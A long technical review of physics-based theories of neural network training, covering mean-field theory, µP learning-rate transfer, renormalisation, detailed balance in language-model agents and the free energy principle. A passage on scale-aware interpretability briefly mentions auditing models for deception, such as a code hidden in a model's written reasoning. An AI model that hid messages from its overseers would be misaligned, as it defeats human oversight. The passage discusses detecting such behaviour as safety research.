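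These weights act on both the signal travelling up through the network and the gradient travelling down. Bordelon and Pehlevan impose the forward and backward relations with delta functions at every time and average over the Gaussian initial weights. After this averaging, the neurons in a layer influence one another only through kernels, and the integrand becomes exp(N × S[kernels]). For large N, the kernels at which S is stationary dominate the integral. This gives a dynamical mean-field theory, in which each neuron responds to the average history of all the others.

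The theory tracks two kernels per layer. Φ(t,s) measures the similarity of the layer's activity on two inputs at two times, and G(t,s) does the same for the gradients. Multiplying the Φ of each layer by the G of the layer above and adding up the products gives the neural tangent kernel, which now changes with time. The input to a typical neuron follows

h(t) = u(t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ [A(t,s) + Δᵤ(s)Φ(t,s)] gᵤ(s) ds.

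Here u(t) is a Gaussian random function whose covariance is Φ, the kernel of the layer below. Δᵤ is the remaining error on example u, gᵤ is the gradient signal at the neuron, and A is the response function of the layer below. A is needed because the same weights carry signals in both directions. Setting the response functions to zero treats the forward and backward weights as independent, as Schoenholz and colleagues did for random networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that this works well near initialisation or when γ₀ is small, but fails once features have changed substantially.

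One solves the equations by iteration, as in kernel adaptation, alternately sampling neurons from the kernels and recomputing the kernels from the neurons. For linear networks no sampling is necessary. With one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal size, the size Δ of the remaining error obeys

dΔ/dt = −2√(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²) × Δ,

where y is the size of the target. The square root is the kernel's strength in the direction of the target, which grows as the network learns. For y = 1, the time to remove 90 per cent of the error falls from 1.15 at γ₀ = 0 to 0.60 at γ₀ = 3. Learning speeds up because the features adapt, and a fixed kernel cannot reproduce this.

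In their main comparison with nonlinear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained tanh networks with three hidden layers on 10 photographs from CIFAR-10. The theory matched the loss over time, the distribution of neuron inputs before and after training, and the kernels in every layer. It matched almost perfectly from a width of about 500. In a linear network with five hidden layers and 100 examples, they also tested a fixed kernel, a first correction for small γ₀, and the theory without response functions. All three deviated from the trained network when feature learning was strong, but the full theory stayed accurate.

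The data set has only ten photographs because solving for the kernels with many more would take too much computation. With P examples and T time points, the kernels are matrices with PT rows, and solving for them takes time proportional to P³T³. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 time points, each matrix would have a million rows and fill about 4 terabytes in single precision. The theory takes less computation than training a network only if the width is much larger than PT. Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation is not fully rigorous and that it assumes P and T stay fixed as the width grows.

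The theory predicts that networks of different widths train in the same way if γ₀ is the same, and this can be tested without solving the equations. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels to distinguish boats from planes, and found that the loss and the last layer's kernel changed in largely the same way at both widths.

### An action that separates architecture from data

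Lee, Lee and Yi (2025), in *Bulk-boundary decomposition of neural networks*, look for an action that is local in depth, meaning it couples only neighbouring layers. Many standard methods of field theory rely on locality, but the loss couples all layers at once when it is written in terms of weights and biases.

They first approximate gradient descent by the motion of a heavily damped particle, with the loss as its potential energy. Then they replace each bias by the total input z of its neuron, using

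bias = z − Σ W × (output of the layer below).

The loss now depends directly on z only at the last layer, and the training input appears only in the first layer's terms. The loss and these input terms form the boundary. The remaining terms form the bulk, which contains no data and, if the layers are alike, has the same form at every depth.

A change of variables cannot by itself predict anything new, and Lee and colleagues report no experiments. The substitution pairs one set of biases with one set of neuron inputs, but a network uses the same biases for many examples, and each example produces different neuron inputs. When training moves to the next example, z therefore jumps in every layer, including the bulk. Lee and colleagues leave a statistical treatment of the random examples for future work, so the decomposition is still only a proposed starting point for a theory of training.

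### How the learning rate should depend on width

The most useful result about wide networks can be derived without a path integral, by requiring that one training step change the features in every layer by an amount that does not depend on the width N.

Suppose a hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of N inputs, where each input has size about 1. The initial weights are random and about 1/√N in size, so the terms partly cancel and the sum is about 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the effects of the N changes add up instead of cancelling. Adam rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, which changes the sum by about Nη. To keep this change fixed as N grows, η must be proportional to 1/N.

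In a language model, the embedding layer looks up a vector of N numbers for each token. One training step changes each number by about η whatever the width, so the embedding layer's learning rate should stay constant as N grows. The output layer again adds up N terms and needs a rate proportional to 1/N. Its initial weights must also be about 1/N in size, because with weights of about 1/√N, coordinated changes of size 1 in the N features would move the output by about √N.

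Under plain gradient descent the gradients themselves depend on the width, which changes some of the exponents:

| Layer | Initial weight size | Learning rate, Adam | Learning rate, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | constant | constant | ∝ N |
| Hidden | ∝ 1/√N | ∝ 1/N | constant |
| Output | ∝ 1/N | ∝ 1/N | ∝ 1/N |

These rules make up the maximal update parametrisation, or µP, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021. Suppose that a learning rate of 0.01 works best for every layer in a model of width 256 trained with Adam. At width 4,096, µP keeps 0.01 for the embedding and divides the other rates by 16, to 0.000625. The engineer tunes only the base rate, here 0.01, and the rules convert it for each layer and width.

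### From small proxies to large language models

In 2022 Yang and co-authors used µP to tune large models by tuning smaller ones, a technique they called µTransfer. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as the training. Lingle later studied transfer in models of up to 10 billion parameters, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

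*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces curves of loss against learning rate, measured on smaller transformers of several widths trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles. With standard settings, the best learning rate falls as the models get wider, whereas under µP it hardly changes. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon said that the technique "was used a lot around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era", but he didn't say which models used it.

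In 2023 Yang and Littwin extended the theory to Adam and similar optimisers. In networks with residual connections, engineers can divide each layer's contribution by the network's depth instead of its square root. Simon and colleagues report that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two cases. Researchers still dispute whether the best learning rate also transfers across depth. Other groups have applied µTransfer to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with parallel branches, where the layers may need updates of different sizes, and fixes only the average update over all layers.

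### Where transfer fails

The width rules do not work for every architecture. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) finds that the learning rate does not transfer between model sizes in the original nGPT, a transformer that keeps its vectors at a fixed length. The paper's modified version, νGPT, shows nearly perfect transfer with no loss of performance.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research finding that µTransfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it further requires adjusting the weight decay. This is a serious limitation for language models, because engineers usually train larger models on more data, which makes training runs longer.

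The derivation may also give the wrong reason for the rule's success. It assumes that updates stay aligned with their inputs, but a large empirical study in 2024 questioned this and arrived at a different parametrisation that performs no worse. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) compares µP with standard settings in 16 variants and attributes its advantage to the embedding layer. When all layers share one learning rate, the hidden layers need a lower rate as the width grows, and the embedding then learns too slowly. Raising only the embedding's rate made standard settings transfer almost as well as µP. If this result holds generally, most of µP's practical benefit comes from how it sets the embedding layer's learning rate.

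Hayou has proved that the best learning rate converges as N grows in deep linear networks. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that such a proof does not settle whether transfer is useful. The proxy has a finite width, so the speed of convergence also matters. If the error in the proxy's best rate is proportional to 1/N, the extra loss falls as 1/N², because the loss is flat near its minimum. If the error is proportional to 1/√N, the extra loss falls only as 1/N, and a small proxy may be a poor guide.

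### How much credit belongs to field theory

Yang and Hu derived µP with Tensor Programs, a mathematical framework that follows each operation in a network as the width goes to infinity. They showed that every way of scaling weights and learning rates that lets a network learn without diverging falls into one of two classes, one with frozen features and one with evolving features. Bordelon and Pehlevan's field theory came a year later and confirmed µP by another method, since it gives the same equations at γ₀ = 1.

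Mean-field ideas contributed earlier. In 2018 several groups studied shallow networks by following the distribution of all neurons instead of individual ones. Dividing the output by the number of neurons, N, comes from that work. Bordelon and co-authors later used dynamical mean-field theory to derive a scaling for depth in residual networks, and Yang and co-authors reached a similar result with Tensor Programs.

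Ringel and colleagues make a separate argument, based on equilibrium field theory, that the output scale, noise and weight decay can be chosen so that the first correction to the Gaussian limit no longer depends on N. For a network four times as wide, they divide the noise and the weight decay by four and suggest using 16 times as many examples. The correction is reliable only for small data sets, which they compare to the early part of training. They acknowledge that nobody has explained why the settings that work best early in training should remain best later.

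The elementary derivation has the same gap, because it covers only one training step. Simon and colleagues also concede that the infinite-width theory does not fully explain why transfer works, because real models are much narrower than the number of examples they train on. They cite evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as the width grows and largely determine the best learning rate. Field theory could help more with explaining transfer than it did with deriving the rule, because it can be used to calculate whole training runs.

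### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They expect it to predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the kernel of a layer, while mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, explains the meaning of individual features. Their evidence comes from exactly solvable models, infinite-size limits, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as µP, and behaviour that many different networks share. They mention Friston's view that the brain performs approximate inference, and consider it plausible that the dynamics of training lead local circuits in artificial networks to do something similar.

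Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η on a loss with curvature c multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the steps overshoot and grow if c exceeds 2/η. In 2021 Cohen and co-authors found that the largest curvature rises during training to about this value and then stays there. With η = 0.01, it levels off near 200. Theories based on gradient flow cannot describe this effect because they assume infinitely small steps. In 2025 Cohen and co-authors described the motion as gradient flow with a penalty on curvature, and the trajectories they calculated closely matched those of realistic networks trained on the full data set at every step.

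This is good evidence that some aspects of training follow simple laws, but weaker evidence that a single theory will cover them all. Simon and colleagues themselves write that theory plays little role in everyday practice, and that solvable nonlinear models each give only a partial account. The curvature result has also not yet been fully extended to training with random batches or to optimisers such as Adam.

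Many theorists assume that a real network is a noisy approximation to an infinitely large one, so finite size saves computation but generally makes performance worse. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They say that finding a general benefit of finite size that cannot be achieved in any other way would refute it, and so count against much of this work. Feature learning in narrow networks with standard scaling does not refute it, because µP produces feature learning at infinite width too.

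## Coarse-grained descriptions of trained networks and language-model agents

Physicists usually describe a large system by averaging over its small-scale details and working with a simpler description of what remains. Renormalisation is a systematic way to do this. Applying it to kernels reproduces known results about how much a network learns from its data. Some researchers hope that it could also identify which details inside a trained network are safe to ignore, but this is still a proposal. Another group has coarse-grained the behaviour of language-model agents by treating each answer as a jump between states. They report that these agents behave roughly like a physical system in equilibrium, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears.

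### Renormalisation step by step

Renormalisation starts from a probability distribution with adjustable parameters and repeats two operations. Coarse-graining averages over the finest remaining details. Rescaling then changes the units so that the new description differs from the old one only in its parameters. A description that no longer changes is a fixed point. Near a fixed point, a parameter is relevant if it grows with each step, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays about the same.

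Take a long list of independent random numbers with the same distribution. Coarse-grain by adding them in pairs, and rescale by dividing each sum by √2. The properties of the distribution then change as follows:

| Property | Change per step | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | multiplied by √2 | relevant |
| Variance | unchanged | marginal |
| Fourth cumulant | halved | irrelevant |

After ten steps the mean is 32 times as large and the fourth cumulant has fallen by a factor of 1,024. If the mean is zero, the distribution approaches a Gaussian whatever its initial shape. Physicists call it universality when many different systems end at the same fixed point.

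Doubling the width of a random network with one hidden layer is the same operation, because its output is a sum over N neurons divided by √N. This is why the fourth cumulant of the output is proportional to 1/N. Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) build on this picture in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, where they treat the infinite-width limit as a fixed point and propose to sort all finite-width corrections into relevant, irrelevant and marginal ones. On this view, a wider network has more parameters but a simpler distribution over functions.

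The sorting depends, however, on whether one varies width or depth. In a deep linear network of depth L and width N, the fourth cumulant is about 6L/N, so doubling the width halves it and doubling the depth doubles it. Doubling the width also produces a different network, without simplifying the description of either one.

### Unlearned modes as extra noise

*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson and colleagues, 2024) coarse-grains the functions that an infinitely wide network can learn. It removes the kernel eigenfunctions that the network cannot learn from the available data. The removed eigenvalues add to the ridge, as a short calculation shows.

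Let g(x) be the combined contribution of the removed eigenfunctions to the output. Before training, g is Gaussian with an average variance of Σλₖ, the sum of their eigenvalues. If f is the remaining part of the output, a training answer y contributes the factor exp[−(f + g − y)²/2T] to the probability. Averaging this factor over g gives, up to a constant,

exp[−(f − y)²/2(T + Σλₖ)].

The formula no longer includes the removed eigenfunctions, and the ridge has grown from T to T + Σλₖ. In the earlier example, removing the thousand eigenfunctions of eigenvalue 0.001 gives a noiseless network a ridge of 1.

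This short version assumes that g takes independent values at different training inputs. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues instead assume that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables when the input is random, and they average over training sets with the replica method. If the removed eigenfunctions are correlated, the ridge depends on the input, and the target function may also shift.

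The procedure stops at the first eigenfunctions that the network can learn, so more examples leave more of them in the description.

Earlier work mostly compared the layers of a network to renormalisation steps. As far as Howard, Jefferson and colleagues know, that work did not lead to analytical predictions of how well networks generalise. Their renormalisation method does, including scaling laws for eigenvalues that fall as a power of their rank. But other methods had already produced these results, so for now the main gain is a clearer account of why unlearnable detail acts as noise.

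### What plays the part of distance

In a magnet, each atom interacts mainly with its neighbours, so a physicist can average over small blocks of atoms and then over larger ones. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of these neighbours. A transformer's attention heads can connect words that are thousands of tokens apart, and inputs that look different can be close under the kernel. Averaging over the wrong neighbours can produce a description that is no simpler than the original, because everything in it interacts with everything else.

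The forum post *Renormalization Redux* names width, depth and some characteristic scale of the data as candidate scales, but leaves it uncertain how they are related. A field theorist objected in the comments that the post had not named a regulator. In particle physics, many calculations give infinite answers unless one first ignores all momenta above some cutoff, called the regulator. Renormalisation then adjusts the constants of the theory so that measurable results no longer depend on the cutoff. The critic asked what the cutoff is for a neural network and what justifies it.

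The authors replied that in discrete systems a rule for grouping the parts can replace a cutoff, and that many such rules are possible. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, for instance, the rule is to pass the distribution of neuron activity through one more layer. This answers the question for random networks, but the authors concede that finding the relevant scales in trained networks is still an open problem.

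### Scale-aware interpretability

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for using renormalisation to understand trained networks and distinguishes two kinds of coarse-graining.

Implicit coarse-graining is coarse-graining that a network performs itself, during training or while processing an input. A clear example is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in stages. At high noise levels only the overall composition is visible, and edges and textures appear later. The noise level therefore serves as the scale, although the model learns how to represent the image at each level. Language models also track slowly changing information, such as topic and tone, alongside the grammar of each sentence, without being explicitly trained to separate the two.

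Researchers apply explicit coarse-graining to a network after it has been trained. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The features depend on the size of the dictionary. Where a small dictionary has one feature for "scientist", a larger one may have separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this splitting to a change of resolution in physics. They argue that an explicit tool should not report distinctions finer than those the network has learned.

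They treat width, learning rate and dictionary size as settings that influence the network's scale, not as the scale itself. They expect the right scale, if a single one exists, to combine several measurable quantities.

Most of all, they want a method with separation of scales. A researcher would choose an observable, such as performance on a task or a sign of deception, and a tolerance ε. The method would return a short list of relevant features and a guarantee that changes in all the others cannot move the observable by more than ε. This would limit how much dangerous behaviour an audit could miss by leaving out details, such as a code concealed in apparently random words of a model's written reasoning.

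Feature splitting is an established observation, and the treatment of unlearned eigenfunctions has been worked out mathematically, but no one has yet done such a calculation for the guarantee. Greenspan and colleagues propose starting with a toy model that has a known hierarchy of features, then building a general tool for real networks, but they leave both to future work. They also warn that neural networks may lack the fixed points on which much of the physics depends.

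### From the typical case to the worst case

Statistical field theory predicts averages and typical fluctuations, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold for one particular network and every input it might receive. The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical one. Suppose an audit discards 1,000 features, each of which can change an output by up to 0.001. Their total effect is typically about 0.03 if the signs are random, but it is 1 if someone finds an input for which all the effects have the same sign.

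The kernel calculation shows the same gap. The thousand eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 0.001 affect the average prediction only through the ridge, but their combined variance is 1, as large as that of the strongest eigenfunction in the example. They are negligible for the average over many networks, but not for the output of one network on one input.

Greenspan and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They would ideally like a strict bound on every discarded component, but the bound they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic. They expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They also mention "dangerously irrelevant" features, a term from physics for parameters that shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. They suggest an empirical check, which is to disturb the discarded directions and measure whether the observable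 changes. This test can refute a claimed bound, but passing it proves little unless the disturbances include the worst ones.

In the discussion of *Renormalization Redux*, one commenter argued that a researcher cannot determine what matters from the network alone. Judging by the effect on the next token would count many changes that have no lasting effect, because a model may go off on a tangent and then return to the topic. People care about the model's effect on the world, which is much harder to define. In the 2026 agenda, the researcher supplies the observable. This makes the mathematical problem well defined, but a guarantee about one observable doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to measure.

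Another commenter asked whether the approach assumes that a network is fairly uniform. With chemical data from every point in a tiger's body, a physicist might work out the tiger's overall thermodynamics without ever identifying its organs. The authors replied that they want to go beyond uniform systems, and gave the example of a metal with impurities. Physicists describe the regular lattice and the distant impurities statistically but treat the nearest few impurities individually. Similarly, a researcher could explain a network's behaviour by describing a few specific circuits individually and the rest of the network statistically.

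This picture is reasonable, but it limits what renormalisation can contribute to safety. A rare and dangerous behaviour may well depend on a specific circuit, which researchers would then have to find by other means. The statistical theory would cover only the rest of the network.

### Detailed balance in language-model agents

One can also coarse-grain a network's outputs instead of its internals. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that repeatedly call a language model. The agent's state f is everything it keeps from one step to the next, such as a word or a formula. The agent puts f into a prompt, and a program reads the new state g from the model's answer. Many answers lead to the same g, so the transition probability P(f→g) is the sum of their probabilities.

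If π(f) is the share of time that the agent spends in state f in the long run, detailed balance is the condition

π(f) P(f→g) = π(g) P(g→f)

for every pair of states. It means that jumps from f to g are as frequent as jumps back. Consider an agent with three states that moves clockwise with probability 0.8 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2. It spends a third of its time in each state, but it keeps circulating clockwise, so it violates detailed balance.

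When the condition holds, every state has a potential V such that

ln[P(f→g)/P(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g).

The agent tends to move towards states with lower potential. The differences in V cancel around any closed loop, so the logarithms on the left must add up to zero. In the three-state example, however, they add up to 3 ln 4, or about 4.16.

Song and colleagues estimate V by minimising

S = Σ P(f→g) exp[−(V(f) − V(g))/2],

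which they call an action, although here it measures how badly the potential fits and is not the exponent of a probability density. With only two states, the minimum satisfies the equation for V exactly, whatever the two probabilities are. The same is true for any set of two-way connections without a closed loop. Only loops can therefore show that detailed balance fails.

In the first task, each model received a word whose letter values (A = 1 to Z = 26) add up to 100 and had to reply with another such word. GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 20,000 attempts each. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 13 and Claude 5. Claude and Gemini kept returning to ATTITUDE. In a separate experiment with 100 starting words, including nonsense such as ZZXX, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE within ten steps.

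Claude went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 attempts but made the reverse jump in only 31 of 3,542. This puts the potential of PERSONAL ln(3,542/31) = 4.7 above that of ATTITUDE. The calculation assumes detailed balance and does not test it. Every pair of words between which Claude jumped in both directions includes ATTITUDE, so these pairs form no loop around which to check the assumption.

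GPT-5 Nano's data do contain loops. Song and colleagues found 140 triplets of words with jumps in both directions between every pair. For each triplet, they compared the probabilities of going around the loop in each direction, which agreed to within roughly the sampling error. This is their cleanest test because it doesn't require a fitted potential.

The second agent used several language models and prompts to search for formulas that fit a data set. It made 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas. Across pairs of formulas, the fitted potential differences correlated with the measured log ratios at r = 0.92, and 620 triplets were again roughly consistent with detailed balance.

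Song and colleagues then used an automated search to find an explicit 49-parameter rule that calculates a formula's potential from features such as its complexity. Among 9,769 transitions with an estimated probability above 0.05, this potential fell in 69.56 per cent, rose in 25.83 per cent and stayed the same in the rest. The transitions therefore have a preferred direction, but an agent can have one without detailed balance. Even a transition that occurred only once exceeds the 0.05 threshold if the agent left the starting formula fewer than 20 times.

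### How strong the evidence is

Song and colleagues fitted the potential to all the transitions and then compared it with the same transitions, so the correlation of 0.92 does not test predictions of new data. The fit is also very flexible because each state has its own potential. The agent left 2,551 of the formulas more than once, whereas the main comparison covers only 1,317 pairs. Song and colleagues added two controls to judge how much of the agreement comes from the fitting procedure. One sends each transition to a random state. The other uses the same amount of data from a simulated agent that obeys detailed balance by construction.

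| Task | Pairs | Measured r | r with random targets | r with detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words with sum 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words with S, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers with digit sum 15, Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words with sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
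| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the agents' states are meaningless strings of random numbers. These agents violate detailed balance, so the condition does not hold automatically. However, the difference between random strings and meaningful tasks is not always large. Among the additional Qwen tasks, the only one with more than 15 pairs reached 0.58, compared with 0.43 for random strings. The control with random targets is also imperfect because it changes which states are connected, and therefore the number of loops. A stronger test would fit the potential to half of the transitions and use it to predict the other half.

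The result also depends on which pairs of states are included. Song and colleagues left out transitions from a state to itself, which is harmless because it rescales all other transitions from that state by the same factor, and such factors cancel around a loop. They also excluded states that the agent left only once, and pairs with very large potential differences. Most importantly, the log ratio exists only for pairs with jumps in both directions. Of the pairs with any recorded jump, about 93 per cent in the formula task and 96 per cent in GPT-5 Nano's word task had jumps in one direction only. The triplet test therefore cannot include a strongly one-way loop, which would be the clearest violation of detailed balance.

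Song and colleagues checked the one-way pairs separately. Most were compatible with the fitted potential, but the agent had made the jump only once in most of them, so they provide little evidence either way. When the researchers restricted the formula data to states with at least 50 recorded departures, r fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The approximate agreement is therefore somewhat weaker in well-sampled states, but it does not depend on poorly sampled ones.

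Song and colleagues suggest that language models may learn underlying potentials instead of sets of rules and strategies, but their results have a simpler explanation. A model that ignored its prompt and always drew words from the same distribution would satisfy detailed balance exactly, with V equal to minus the logarithm of each word's probability. A model that multiplied each word's popularity by a similarity score that is the same in both directions would also satisfy it exactly. Claude's and Gemini's rapid return to ATTITUDE from almost any starting word fits this explanation well.

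### Later measurements on newer models

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, ask where such a potential could come from. They look at post-training, in which a model that can already predict text learns from rewards. A common method maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. If Q(i→j) is the original transition probability and R the reward, the ideal result is

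P(i→j) = Q(i→j) exp[R(i→j)/β]/Zᵢ,

a Boltzmann distribution with negative reward as energy and β as temperature. Suppose that the reward is u(j), so that it depends only on the state the agent reaches. Then

ln[P(i→j)/P(j→i)] = ln[Q(i→j)/Q(j→i)] + [u(j)/β + ln Zⱼ] − [u(i)/β + ln Zᵢ].

Apart from the first term, the right side is the value of a quantity at state j minus its value at state i, which is the form a potential difference takes. When β is small, this difference usually dominates. Training on such rewards should therefore produce detailed balance, while rewards that depend on the route can prevent it.

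They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B with two small tasks, choosing the next of 8 safety tests and the next of 12 steps in a physics problem. They used the original probabilities and the rewards, with one constant calibrated per task, to predict how each transition probability would change. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89. Over eight rounds of training, the log ratios also agreed better with a fitted potential. The safety task is the better test of this agreement, because the physics states form a single ring and a potential can fail on a ring in only one way. Lowering the sampling temperature made the choices more concentrated but did not improve the agreement, so the improvement during training is not just a result of more concentrated choices.

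These results support the idea that training can create a potential, but they count against the earlier paper's conjecture that detailed balance is universal in language-model generation. Google's Gemma-4-E4B started the safety task with an r of 0.10 and reached 0.51 after training, with wide error margins. Even 0.51 is weak evidence, because the task has 28 pairs of states and 7 independent potential differences, and an ordinary least-squares fit to random log ratios would give an r of about 0.5. Song and Zhu also co-wrote the first paper, so this is not an independent replication, and they used small models and states they defined themselves.

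*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for agents that propose changes to their own plugins and keep those that pass a test. The language model's proposals are biased towards its existing tendencies and past results, and the test keeps removing the failures. The agent should then settle into a steady state that is not an equilibrium, like a river that keeps its shape while water flows through it. The argument is heuristic and applies to a different kind of agent, but Song and colleagues also caution that detailed balance may fail when an agent's states depend heavily on tools and its environment, as they do in many practical agents.

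## The free energy principle and its argument from Markov blankets

Proponents of the free energy principle try to show, from the physics of things that persist, that such things can be described as agents with beliefs. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, whereas many biological theories are about what things must do in order to exist. They answer that one can interpret the inside of any such thing as inferring the state of its surroundings across a statistical boundary, the Markov blanket. Critics have found gaps in several steps of the derivation, and defenders of the principle have accepted some of these criticisms.

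### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The state x of the world changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + noise. Here f, the flow, is a fixed rule, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 2Γ.
2. The system has a steady state, a probability density p(x) that no longer changes.
3. The variables fall into four groups, which are external states e, sensory states s, active states a and internal states m. Internal and external states do not influence each other directly. External states do not influence active states, and internal states do not influence sensory states.
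4. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket b. Given b, the inside and the outside are statistically independent: p(e,m|b) = p(e|b) p(m|b).
5. Therefore the internal states encode beliefs about the external states, and on average they change so as to lower variational free energy.

The second premise makes it possible to write the flow in terms of the steady state. If V(x) = −ln p(x) and ∇V is its slope, then in the simplest case

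f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇V(x).

The term −Γ∇V pushes the system towards more probable states and balances the spreading caused by noise. The term Q∇V moves the system among equally probable states. This movement, called solenoidal flow, breaks detailed balance. Langevin training is the special case in which Q is zero and V is the loss divided by the temperature.

To reach the conclusion, Friston pairs two things that both depend on b, the most likely internal state m(b) and the distribution p(e|b) of external states. The internal state then serves as a label for a belief q(e). If certain parts of Q are zero, the average flow of the internal states follows the slope of −ln p(b,m). This is close to the slope of the free energy

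F(b,m) = −ln p(b,m) + KL(q‖p(e|b)),

provided that the second term stays roughly constant.

A very simple system satisfies all of this. Take three beads in a warm fluid, with springs joining the middle bead to each outer one and further springs tying the outer beads to fixed points. With suitable units, their positions follow

de/dt = −e + 0.5b + noise,

db/dt = −b + 0.5e + 0.5m + noise,

dm/dt = −m + 0.5b + noise,

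where the single variable b stands for both sensory and active states. Each noise term has variance 2, so Γ = 1. The steady state has V = ½(e² + b² + m²) − 0.5b(e + m), up to a constant. No term contains both e and m, so the outer beads are independent given the middle one. For a given b, each outer bead has an average position of 0.5b and a variance of 1. The average position of the right bead therefore equals the best estimate of the position of the left bead, and by the principle's definitions the right bead encodes a belief about the left one.

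### Three versions of the principle

The premises have changed since Friston first stated the argument in full in *Life as we know it* (2013). Biehl, Pollock and Kanai pointed out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) that the 2013 and 2019 versions are different proposals, although the later papers do not say so.

| Version | What defines the blanket | What encodes the belief |
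|---|---|---|
| 2013 | missing direct influences | the internal state itself |
| 2019 | independence in the steady state | the most likely internal state, given the blanket |
| 2022–2023 | independence in the steady state, or of whole paths | the most likely internal state or path |

A path is the complete history of a variable over some period. Friston and colleagues introduced densities over paths alongside steady states because a "thing" defined by a probability density exists only as long as that density lasts. The density over paths stays the same even when the density over states changes from moment to moment.

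### Random dynamics and the steady state

The first two premises have drawn the least criticism. Biehl and colleagues note that the formula for the flow assumes Gaussian noise without memory, and that it is generally only approximate for nonlinear systems when Q and Γ are constant. The 2022 version adds a correction term for cases where Q varies with the state.

Living things grow, age and die, so they have no permanent steady state. Friston and colleagues therefore require only that the density stay constant over a particular timescale. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but the modeller must choose the timescale. The system must also revisit its typical states often enough on that timescale for a distribution over them to be meaningful.

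### Missing influences do not guarantee a blanket

The most damaging objection concerns the step from the third premise to the fourth. A small change to the beads shows the problem. Suppose that b influences both e and m, but neither of them influences b:

de/dt = −e + b, db/dt = −b, dm/dt = −m + b,

each with the same noise as before. This could describe a hand that shakes an object while the brain senses the hand's movement. There is still no direct influence between e and m.

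In the steady state, the average of every product of two variables stays constant. The average of b² shrinks at the rate 2⟨b²⟩ and the noise adds 2, so ⟨b²⟩ = 1. The same reasoning gives the other entries of the covariance matrix:

| | e | b | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Gaussian variables e and m are independent given b exactly when their entry in the inverse of this matrix is zero. The determinant is 1.5, and the entry is

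(0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = −1/6.

So e and m remain dependent once b is known, with a correlation of 0.2, because both respond to b with a delay. The hand's position a moment ago affected both the object and the brain, and it cannot be determined exactly from the hand's present position.

The entry is zero for the original beads. Their influences are equally strong in both directions, so Q is zero and the inverse covariance matrix is the matrix of influences with the signs reversed. Two beads that don't influence each other directly are then conditionally independent given the rest, but this correspondence fails when influences run only one way.

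Biehl and colleagues give an example with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. Each variable decays at rate 1, and every permitted influence has strength −2/3. The entry of the inverse covariance matrix for the internal and external variables is −12/85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket. They also found a system in which the internal and external variables influence each other directly but are independent given the blanket. The absence of direct influence therefore doesn't imply conditional independence, or vice versa.

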